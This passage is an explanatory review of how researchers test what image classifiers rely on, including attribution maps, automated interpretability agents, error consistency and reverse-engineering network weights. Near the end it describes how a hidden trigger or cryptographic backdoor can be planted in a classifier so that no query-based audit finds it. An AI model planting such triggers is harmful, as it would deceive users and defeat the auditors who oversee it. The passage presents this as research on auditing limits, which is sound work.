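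| New background | If water matters | If blue matters | If pasting does the damage | If only the boat matters | Invented result: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue water | high | high | low | high | 91% |
| Grey water | high | low | low | high | 88% |
| Blue concrete | low | high | low | high | 62% |
| Grey concrete | low | low | low | high | 58% |

Water changes the result by 29.5 points and blue changes it by 3.5, so the prediction holds. Pasting alone lowers the result by about 9 points. If all four results had been near 70%, the researcher would have had to reject the hypothesis, no matter how clearly the map highlighted the water.

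The result supports a narrower claim than "the classifier recognises boats by the water". On grey concrete, 58% of the boats kept their label, so the classifier did not need water to recognise most of them. Concrete might also count as evidence for "truck". Testing a fifth background, such as sand, would help to check this. The classifier may also respond to ripples or a flat horizon rather than to water itself.

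The uncertainty in these percentages comes from the choice of photographs. Taylor and Taylor recommend treating the photographs as the random sample, rather than treating different networks as members of one population, the way psychologists treat people.

### Do explanations help people predict the classifier?

A person who has learned a correct explanation should be able to predict the classifier's answers to new pictures. To test this, Colin, Fel and colleagues (*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, 2021) recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks and, after screening, analysed the responses of about 240 people per task. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones.

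One group studied only the pictures and the classifier's answers. Six groups also saw attribution maps, with a different method used for each group. A control group saw maps of the parts of a picture that tend to draw people's attention, which don't depend on the classifier. Nobody saw a map while predicting, because a map can give away the answer.

In the first task, a network trained on biased photographs told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that people could not separate by shape. In the third, ResNet-50 had to tell kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confuses. In both animal tasks, half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so knowing the right animal did not help people predict its answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds, for four of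 the six methods. Guessing would give 50%.

| Map shown during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Control map | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Saliency | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |

Of these four methods, only occlusion works from outputs alone. It clearly helped with the huskies and wolves, but its gain on the leaves was not statistically significant. No method helped with the foxes.

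Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Knowing that a network relies on the ear to identify a fox helps little if the other species also has ears and the network responds to some detail of their shape. Consistent with this, maps helped people less when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked alike, though this comparison covers only three tasks. A common measure of faithfulness, which tracks how far the class score falls as the top-ranked pixels are removed, did not predict which maps would help people, and if anything, maps that scored higher on it were less useful.

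A person can predict a classifier's responses well without having learned the right cause. If every test picture with water is also blue, someone who believes the classifier relies on blue will predict just as well as someone who believes it relies on water. The test pictures therefore have to include cases where the rival explanations predict different responses, such as boats on blue concrete.

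Because tests with people are slow and expensive, some researchers now use language models to predict the classifier's answers instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports two problems with this in experiments on text classifiers. First, when the category names were meaningful, a language model matched more than 70% of the classifier's answers on several datasets without seeing any explanations or examples of those answers. Half of the test items were classifier errors, so always giving the correct category would have scored only 50%, and the language model must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Second, adding explanations changed the language model's predictions only slightly.

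When the category names were replaced with labels such as "Class 1", the best-scoring explanation was a dummy that only revealed which category each label stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend using such a dummy as a baseline and including a larger share of the classifier's errors.

### Planting a cue in the training pictures

A more direct check is to plant a cue in the training pictures and see whether the method finds it, as Borji and Lin did with a small cross in the corner of handwritten digits. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) planted four cues at once in small pictures of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue pointed to the right animal in 95% of the training pictures. Because Alavi had drawn the cues, a program could reverse any of them exactly without changing the animal.

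A tester checking several cues can easily stop too soon. Suppose the animal itself adds 3 to the log-odds of the right answer, and each of two planted cues adds 2 when it points to that answer and subtracts 2 when it points to the other. When both cues point to the right answer, the total is 7. Reversing either one lowers the total to 3, which leaves the label unchanged. Reversing both lowers it to −1, and the network mislabels the animal. A tester who looked only at labels and stopped after reversing each cue separately would conclude that neither mattered. Alavi saw this stopping rule fail in the image experiment and recommends measuring the change in raw scores instead. In simulations with simple linear classifiers, ranking the cues by this change put them in the right order 94 to 98% of the time.

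An experimenter who plants a cue in the training pictures knows it is there, but must still confirm that the network learned to use it, by making edits that change only the cue. Explanations may also not help people find the planted cue. Colin and colleagues describe an experiment on synthetic pictures in which none of the explanations tested helped people identify the planted attributes better than no explanation.

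### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examine what a person can infer from an attribution about the effect of a small change. For example, would the class score rise, fall or stay the same if one pixel became slightly brighter? Their theorems cover methods with two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the score for this picture and the average score over a set of baseline pictures:

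φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_p = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here φ_j is the attribution of feature j, f(x) is the score for picture x, and X is a picture drawn from the baseline. The second property, linearity, applies when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Each feature's attribution must then be the same as if its function were the whole model.

Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. SHAP averages the effect of revealing a feature over many combinations of the others. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of the score along a path from a baseline picture, often a black one. The theorems do not cover occlusion, LIME or RISE in general, because these methods need not be complete.

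The proof makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range in question.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any of the ways under consideration inside that range, and to follow straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks usually satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, some model exists for every combination of behaviour inside the range and attribution value. The invented models below show why. Each depends on a single feature, the brightness of a watermark, which is 0.5 in the picture and 0 in the baseline. Completeness therefore requires the attribution to equal the score at 0.5 minus the score at 0.

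| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at brightness 0 (baseline) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Score at 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Score at 0.5 (the picture) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Score at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Attribution | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Effect of brightening slightly | none | rises | falls | rises |

The first three models have the same attribution but respond in three different ways. Model D's attribution is zero, although its score changes steeply. The attribution depends on the distant baseline, while the question is about values near 0.5.

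It follows that, for any rule that uses only the attribution,

sensitivity ≤ 1 − specificity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting an effect that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst by that measure. A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, and no rule can score above 0.5 on one without scoring below 0.5 on the other. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to groups of features.

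This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show whether trained networks behave this way. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well explanation methods predicted whether small changes to a feature affected the output, and in which direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. On the three image datasets, so did LIME and two gradient-based methods. But the features in the image tests were single pixels, and few people ask what one pixel does, so the experiment gives less reason to doubt what a map shows about large regions.

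*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related theorem. No ranking of strongly correlated features, such as water and blue, can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to ask the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, change it many times and see whether the score moves. If the score cannot change faster than some rate L, a change of at least ε must show up over a whole stretch of values, so random tries will eventually find it. With n tries over a range of width δ,

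chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

and there are no false alarms. (This form assumes that the largest change is not at the very end of the range.) For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five tries give a 92% chance. If L is 100, a 90% chance takes about 575 tries. Varying ten pixels together takes roughly 20,000 tries even with L = 1, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

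Often the researcher can ask a simpler question, such as whether one particular replacement for a watermark changes the score. Answering it takes two runs of the network, one with the watermark and one with the replacement. The boat experiment likewise tests the effect of water directly instead of inferring it from a map.

### Programs that run the experiments

Testing hypotheses by hand takes time, and a researcher may never think of the right one. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) automated the process with a program built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The program proposes cues that a classifier might rely on, generates or edits pictures to test them, and examines the resulting scores. It then checks its conclusion by generating ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score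 low. If the two groups do not differ enough, it revises the conclusion and starts again. It usually stops after two to four rounds, and ten rounds cost about $3.

Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 artificial classifiers, each built to rely on a known cue. Each classifier combined an object detector with a program that lowered the score when a chosen attribute was missing, so a bird might score high only on a beach. The agent's conclusions predicted the classifiers' scores better than conclusions from three simpler methods did. However, when a language model judged which description was closer to the truth, it chose the agent's only 59 to 62% of the time for strong cues, where 50% would mean no advantage. Neither measure shows how often the agent named the correct cue.

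Ten more classifiers had two cues each. For five of them, a high score required both cues, such as a *wooden* bench on a *beach*. For the other five, either cue was enough.

| Classifiers (five of each kind) | Found neither cue | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues required, self-checking agent | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Both cues required, agent without self-checks | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Either cue enough, self-checking agent | 3 | 1 | 1 |
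| Either cue enough, agent without self-checks | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the agent stops once it has found one cue, but for three of the five "either" classifiers it found none. A more likely reason, which also explains why occlusion fails, is that the presence of one cue hides the effect of removing the other. One classifier preferred benches that were wooden or on a beach. A metal bench on a beach still scores high, so removing the wood seems to have no effect. For this classifier, the agent settled on traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings.

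The picture generator can also mislead the agent. When asked for a person wearing a tie, the generator almost always drew a man. Because its pictures rarely showed anyone else wearing one, the agent needed more rounds to discover that a tie detector relied on the wearer being a man. When Li and colleagues sabotaged half of the generator's prompts, the agent noticed in 80% of the affected trials.

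On real models, the agent concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom and that YOLOv8, an object detector, recognises pedestrians partly by the crosswalk. The researchers checked such conclusions on real photographs. YOLOv8's average pedestrian score was 0.49 for photographs with a crosswalk and 0.07 for those without. CLIP's average wine-glass score was almost the same with the cue the agent had found (0.21) as without it (0.20). The pedestrian result lacks the control used in the boat experiment. People on crosswalks may also be closer to the camera or less hidden, and only an edit that changes the crosswalk alone would show whether the crosswalk itself raises the score.

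Later work has automated other parts of the process. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes a program that edits individual features with an image generator. The program revealed that two networks with similar accuracy relied on quite different irrelevant features. SpRAy, an older method that looks for suspicious patterns across many attribution maps, did not reliably detect these features. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies the same cycle of forming a hypothesis and testing it with generated pictures to neurons in the monkey visual system, with unrelated photographs as a control.

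Such agents are difficult to evaluate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can appear to rediscover a published explanation that it has memorised, and that the published explanation may be incomplete.

Proposing hypotheses may now be easier than testing them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined four case studies in which an interpretability tool had found the cause of a language model's odd behaviour. Given only a description of the behaviour, other language models named that cause within their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

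The test still depends on an edit that changes only one thing. In one version of Alavi's procedure, a program compares the pictures a classifier gets wrong with those it most clearly gets right, and proposes differences in context as possible cues. It then compares each edit with a placebo of the same kind, such as a swap to another background of the same type, because any large edit can change the scores. Given a library of exact edits, the program picked the right ones on two standard test sets, Waterbirds and UrbanCars. When it generated the edits itself, retraining on them improved the classifier on five of six test sets, but by less than retraining on the exact edits did.

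## What do responses leave undetermined about the network inside?

A carefully controlled edit can show that a crosswalk raises a network's pedestrian score, but not how the network uses the crosswalk to compute that score. Two networks could give the same answers in different ways. This is a problem of identifiability, or whether the available data could distinguish one account of a system from its rivals. Any inference from similar responses to a similar mechanism depends on identifiability, whether we compare two networks or a network and a person.

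### Do systems that make the same mistakes work alike?

Average performance says little about this. The five PsyPhy networks had similar response curves, but two networks can each be right 80% of the time at some degree of blur and fail on different photographs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore compared errors picture by picture, using a measure called error consistency:

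κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For two networks that are each right on 800 of 1,000 pictures, the expected agreement is 0.68. The table shows four ways their errors might overlap.

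| Errors fall on the same pictures | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Observed agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 600 | 0 | 400 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| As often as chance predicts | 640 | 40 | 320 | 0.68 | 0 |
| More often than chance predicts | 720 | 120 | 160 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Always | 800 | 200 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

The measure doesn't distinguish between different wrong labels. If one network labels a cat "dog" and the other labels it "clock", they count as agreeing.

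On the cue-conflict images, the average error consistency between two people was 0.331. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, and slightly higher, 0.080, between people and AlexNet, a network from 2012. The networks agreed far more with one another. The highest value, 0.793, was between ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which differ greatly in depth and in how their layers connect. CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops that its designers had presented as the best current model of the primate visual system, scored 0.711 with ResNet-50 and 0.066 with people.

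Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks use fairly similar strategies and people use a different one. They also pointed out that shared errors cannot prove a shared strategy. For example, the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort always return the same result but work differently.

Treating shared errors as a necessary sign of a shared strategy is too strict for noisy observers. Suppose a person judges 1,000 equally difficult pictures twice and errs only because of perceptual noise. The two sets of errors would be unrelated, so error consistency would be about zero, even though the person used the same strategy both times.

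How alike two systems seem also depends on how finely one compares them. Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, collected about a million answers from 1,472 people and tested five monkeys on the same tasks. Each task was a choice between two of 24 objects, such as a zebra and a dog. They tested the networks by training new classifiers on activations from a late layer. The networks tended to confuse the same pairs of objects as people and monkeys did. But in predicting which individual pictures of an object the primates would find hard, every network fell well short of the primates' own consistency.

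### How certain is a measured similarity?

The highest error consistency two networks can reach depends on their accuracies. If one network is right 95% of the time and another 55%, the value cannot exceed 0.12, even if the weaker network misses every picture that the stronger one misses. If one network makes no errors, the value is zero whatever errors the other makes. Some of the low agreement between people and networks on difficult images may therefore just reflect a difference in accuracy.

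Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret error consistency using a statistical model in which one observer copies the other's result on some share of the trials and responds independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, error consistency equals the share copied, so the 0.50 in the table corresponds to copying half the time. If their accuracies differ, the interpretation still works when the observer being copied is right exactly half the time. The model does not imply that either observer actually copies the other.

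The model can also be used to estimate how many trials an experiment needs. Even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval for error consistency is about 0.2 wide, roughly the difference between people and networks in the 2021 tests of 52 networks. Klein and colleagues reanalysed those tests by repeatedly resampling the trials. People still agreed with one another more than networks agreed with people. The ranking of the networks was less certain, because every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their similarity to primate brains and behaviour, any of the top ten could have been second on this measure.

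They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%. The accuracy target conflicts slightly with their advice to choose pictures that people get right half the time so that the copying interpretation holds. Experimenters have to decide which matters more.

### Would the right model win?

Researchers often look for a mechanism by comparing many candidate models and treating the one that best predicts people's answers as the best account of human vision. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) tested this procedure on data produced by one of the candidates, so the right answer was known.

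The task was to choose the odd one out of three pictures of objects. Avitan and Golan used 20 vision networks and about 4.5 million human answers. For each network, they took the activations of a late layer and multiplied them by an adjustable table of weights, which they fitted to the human answers. The similarity S between two pictures is the inner product of their adjusted activations (multiply matching values and add up the products). The probability that picture a is the odd one out is then

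P(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

So picture a is likely to be the odd one out when b and c are similar to each other. T sets the amount of randomness, and the researchers chose it so that the simulated answers varied as much as people's. In the human data, one person's answer matched the majority of the others 67.8% of the time.

In each simulation, one of the 20 fitted networks produced the answers. Each of the 20 then started again from its original activations, with a new table of weights fitted to those answers, and predicted further answers about new pictures. The procedure succeeded if the network that had produced the answers predicted the new ones best. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

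With a few thousand answers, the network that had produced the data ranked first less than 20% of the time. The figure was below 50% with 100,000 answers and below 80% even with 4.2 million. The mistakes followed a pattern in which a ResNet-50 from CLIP, trained on pictures paired with text, often ranked first when another network had produced the data.

Refitting blurred the differences between the networks. Suppose one model compares objects mainly by colour and another mainly by size. Shown a large red ball, a small red ball and a large blue ball, the first picks the blue ball as the odd one out and the second picks the small one. But if both models contain information about colour and size, an experimenter can make either imitate the other by refitting the weights. Real networks do not contain exactly the same information, so refitting hides only part of the difference. Networks whose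 activations had changed most in the original fit to human answers were harder to identify, which is consistent with this explanation.

Avitan and Golan found that allowing less adjustment made the right network easier to identify but all the networks worse at predicting human answers. Limiting every network to the same number of adjustable weights did not help. They suggest choosing pictures on which the candidate networks disagree, as experimental psychologists do with rival hypotheses.

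Their result is less worrying for comparisons between the outputs of fixed classifiers, which involve no refitting. The problem may be worse in studies of human vision than in the simulations, because the true mechanism is probably not among the candidates.

### Similar predictions, different maps

Attribution maps might show which evidence the good models share, even if the responses cannot identify a single model. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) examined six networks that predicted how authentic people would find 1,367 AI-generated pictures. For each network, they kept the weights fixed and trained ten versions of a small add-on to predict the average rating from 25 people. The versions differed in their random starting values and training pictures.

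Ratings of authenticity correlated strongly with ratings of image quality (r = 0.84), so a network could predict authenticity ratings by tracking quality. The third column below shows the correlation that remains after removing the part that quality explains. The last column compares Grad-CAM maps from the ten versions of one network. Grad-CAM computes these maps from the activations and gradients of a late layer.

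| Network | Correlation with authenticity ratings | Correlation after removing quality | Similarity of maps between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The maps were stable across versions of the same network, partly because only the add-on changed. Retraining the whole network might have changed them more. Grad-CAM maps from different networks agreed moderately at best. Maps made by masking small squares of the picture hardly agreed at all, except between the two VGG networks (0.35), and LIME gave similar results.

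One possible explanation is that the maps are wrong. LIME's linear formulas captured only about 44 to 60% of the variation in the networks' predictions for altered pictures, so its maps are rough summaries at best. The researchers averaged the Grad-CAM maps over ten versions of each network before comparing them, but they made the masking maps from a single version, so some of the disagreement in the masking maps could be noise.

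The other reading is that the maps are right and the networks use different evidence. The VGG results support this reading without relying on any map. Once quality is removed, VGG predictions have almost no relation to authenticity, while the other four networks' predictions are still related to it.

Further experiments could distinguish between the two readings. Suppose one network's map marks a person's hands and another's marks the background. An experimenter could repaint each region, without otherwise changing how realistic it looks, and measure how each network's predicted rating changes.

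| | Network 1, hands | Network 1, background | Network 2, hands | Network 2, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The networks use different evidence | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Both use the hands, and the second map is wrong | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Both use both regions, and each map is incomplete | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Re Depaolini and Hasson cautiously conclude that such maps are weak evidence about how people judge authenticity. Averaging the predictions of all 60 versions matched human ratings better (0.73) than any single network did, but this does not show which of the networks, if any, uses the same cues as people.

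### The same picture from two different networks

Networks can differ inside even when their outputs match almost perfectly. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that each draw one picture of a skull. Unlike a classifier, each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it once for each pixel produces the whole picture.

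The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, while a program randomly changed the networks that generated them. The researchers converted this network to a standard layered form. They then built a second network with the same architecture, started it from random weights, and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the skull.

The two networks produce pictures of a skull that look identical. In the Picbreeder network, many units respond symmetrically to the left and right of the picture from an early layer onwards, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, after twelve layers of patchy patterns. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network might make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts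 the picture in ways that have no obvious meaning.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large AI models have similar internal disorder, which could make it harder for them to learn or to handle unfamiliar material. A network that draws one skull is weak evidence for that, but much better evidence for the narrower point that matching outputs do not guarantee matching internal organisation.

However, the two networks matched on a grid of pixels, and only as closely as training allowed. An experimenter might have distinguished them by querying points between the grid points or outside the picture. How much could an experimenter learn from unlimited queries and exact answers?

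### Reading weights from bends

For some networks, responses can reveal nearly everything inside. Most classifiers in the early experiments use units called ReLUs, which add up their weighted inputs and return the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's raw scores change along straight lines except where a unit switches on or off, so a bend in the scores reveals a unit.

Take a toy network with one input, x, and two hidden units:

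f(x) = 2 · max(0, x − 1) − 3 · max(0, x − 2)

An experimenter who doesn't know the formula can still measure the output.

| x | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

The slope is 0 up to x = 1, 2 between x = 1 and x = 2, and −1 after that. The two bends mean there are two units, assuming that no two units switch at the same point. The slope changes by +2 at the first bend and by −3 at the second, which gives the strength of each unit's effect. Both units must be off on the flat stretch to the left, because effects of +2 and −3 could not cancel.

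Two things remain undetermined: the order in which the computer lists the units, and how each unit's strength divides between its incoming and outgoing weights. For example, 2 · max(0, x − 1) and 1 · max(0, 2x − 2) are equal for every x. Neither ambiguity affects the network's answer to any input.

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) extended this idea to networks with many inputs and layers. With two inputs, a first-layer unit switches along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs. A unit in a later layer switches along a line that bends wherever it crosses the line of a unit in an earlier layer. Straight lines therefore identify the first layer, and the sharpness of each bend gives the weight between two units. With more inputs, the lines become flat or bent surfaces.

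Their program finds these surfaces by querying points along random lines through the input space and locating each change of slope. It then queries nearby points to find the direction of the surface, and distant ones to check whether the surface continues without bending. They proved that this can recover the architecture and weights, up to reordering and rescaling, for almost all fully connected ReLU networks that meet certain conditions, mainly that the surfaces of any two connected units cross. If one unit is always off when the next is on, for instance, small changes to the weight between them do not affect the output.

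*Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023) describes a program that, in experiments, accurately recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, including some trained on handwritten digits. It also recovered most of the second layer in two-layer networks. The paper notes that a 2020 method needs far fewer queries, but takes longer to run and requires knowing the architecture in advance.

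The method is much harder to use on an ordinary image classifier. Max pooling creates bends of its own, so the method does not apply to networks that use it. For convolutional layers, the method treats every copy of a filter as a separate unit. VGG-16's first layer would then have about 3.2 million units, and a full-size colour picture has 150,528 input values. Rolnick and Körding expect the number of queries needed for the first layer to grow at least in proportion to the product of these two numbers, about 480 billion.

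The experimenter also needs precise numbers. Class scores are enough in principle, because they give the differences between raw scores. But rounding the class scores to two decimal places would hide most of the bends, and adding noise to them defeats the method. A service that returns only labels reveals no slopes.

An experimenter who recovered a network's weights from its responses would have identified the network, but would still not know why it gives any particular answer.

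### Guessing the architecture

Many practical questions can be answered with much less information than the full set of weights. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh et al. (2017) tried to infer general properties of a classifier, such as its number of layers, whether it used max pooling, and which part of the data it was trained on. They trained thousands of handwritten-digit classifiers with different combinations of twelve such properties, then trained another network to guess the properties from a classifier's answers to 100 images. They tested this network on classifiers it had not seen.

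| What the guessing network received | Properties guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 34.9% |
| Most likely digit for each picture | 39.5% |
| Least likely digit for each picture | 54.4% |
| All ten digits in order of likelihood | 69.7% |
| Class scores | 73.4% |
| Class scores for specially designed pictures | 80.1% |

The most likely digit reveals little about the network because accurate classifiers nearly always agree on it. They differ more in which digits they rank last. Designing pictures for the test can partly make up for having only labels. In 94.8% of cases, the label a classifier gave to a single designed picture revealed whether it used max pooling.

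On ImageNet, guesses about which of five families a network belonged to were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The guesses were based on class scores for 100 ordinary photographs. Two networks from the ResNet and DenseNet families, which were among the five, had the highest error consistency in the 2020 study. Networks can thus make very similar mistakes and still have distinctive class scores.

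This works only because the experimenter has similar networks to learn from. When the unknown digit classifiers had more layers than any network the method was trained on, it kept about 81% of its advantage over chance in predicting the other properties. *DREAM* (2024) addresses a related problem, where the unknown network was trained on a different kind of data than the experimenter's networks.

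Correctly inferring a network's design from its responses also doesn't explain those responses. Even if the class scores reveal that a network uses max pooling, max pooling may not have caused any particular answer. To show that padding causes some location effects, researchers had to change the padding and see what happened.

### Behaviour that queries cannot find

A network can also behave in ways that its ordinary responses never reveal. Suppose someone builds a classifier that works normally unless 128 chosen pixels match a secret pattern of odd and even brightness values, in which case it always answers "school bus". Changing a brightness value by 1 switches it between odd and even without visibly altering the picture, so anyone who knows the pattern can get that answer for almost any picture. There are 2¹²⁸ possible patterns, and a tester making a billion queries a second would need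 about 10²² years to try them all.

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved a much stronger result of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They showed how a dishonest trainer could add a hidden trigger to any classifier using a digital signature, which computers use to check who sent a message. The altered classifier behaves like the original unless the picture carries a valid signature. The trainer, who holds the key, can slightly change any picture to add a signature and get a different answer. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find a picture on which the two classifiers differ, and cryptographers believe no feasible amount of computing can do that.

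This is consistent with the results on recovering weights. A program that searches along random lines can find a unit only if some of the lines cross the surface where the unit switches. Rolnick and Körding mention that such a surface may be hard to find if it encloses a limited region. A planted trigger can make that region vanishingly small.

The proof concerns a deliberate attack, and gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces anything so well hidden. But it does show that a tester cannot rule out a planted trigger from the responses alone, however many pictures they try. Confidence that there isn't one must come partly from knowing who trained the network and how.

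### What access to the inside adds, and what it leaves open

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue against relying on queries alone to audit AI systems in general. An auditor with the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, examine and alter activations, and retrain the system to see whether it has abilities it does not normally show. They also argue for access to information such as the training data and documentation. For an image classifier, the training data might show directly that most pictures of boats include water.

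Altering hidden units can distinguish networks that no query could. Suppose network P has one hidden unit and returns 2 · max(0, x), and network Q has two identical units and returns max(0, x) + max(0, x). Their outputs are equal for every x, but if an experimenter switches off one hidden unit in each, P returns 0 and Q returns half its former output. The theorem on recovering weights excludes this case because Q's two units switch at the same point. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the skull networks similarly, as equivalent under observation but different under intervention.

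Even someone who can read every weight may not find a planted trigger. For certain simple types of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed triggers that are undetectable with this access, again under cryptographic assumptions.

Internal access does not always lead to a single explanation either, partly because researchers have to choose which quantities inside the network to describe. In an invented example, two units respond to wheels and windows.

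| | Wheel only | Window only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Half the sum of the two units | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half the difference (unit 1 minus unit 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two units may each respond to a mix of wheels and windows, while the sum of their activities tracks only wheels and the difference tracks only windows. Describing the network by the individual units or by their sum and difference gives exactly the same information. To choose between these descriptions, one could change each quantity separately and see which changes have a simple effect on the later layers.

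Kumar and colleagues considered whether their skull network looked disordered only because they had described it in the wrong terms. They examined other combinations of its units and changed many weights at once in random directions, and the disorder remained. This makes that explanation less plausible, though nobody can try every possible description.

Redundancy is another reason. Either of two groups of units may be enough to produce the label "school bus", which causes the same difficulties as a picture in which either of two regions is enough.

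There may also be no short explanation. Wichmann and Geirhos prefer simple models but accept that something as complex as object recognition may need a model that is hard to understand. A complete account of every weight and activation would then be accurate but of little use to a person.

How narrowly an explanation must identify a network depends on its purpose. Listing the units in a different order doesn't make a different network. Someone who only wants to predict answers can also treat P and Q as the same network, but an engineer who plans to remove half of the units to save memory needs to know which of the two it is.
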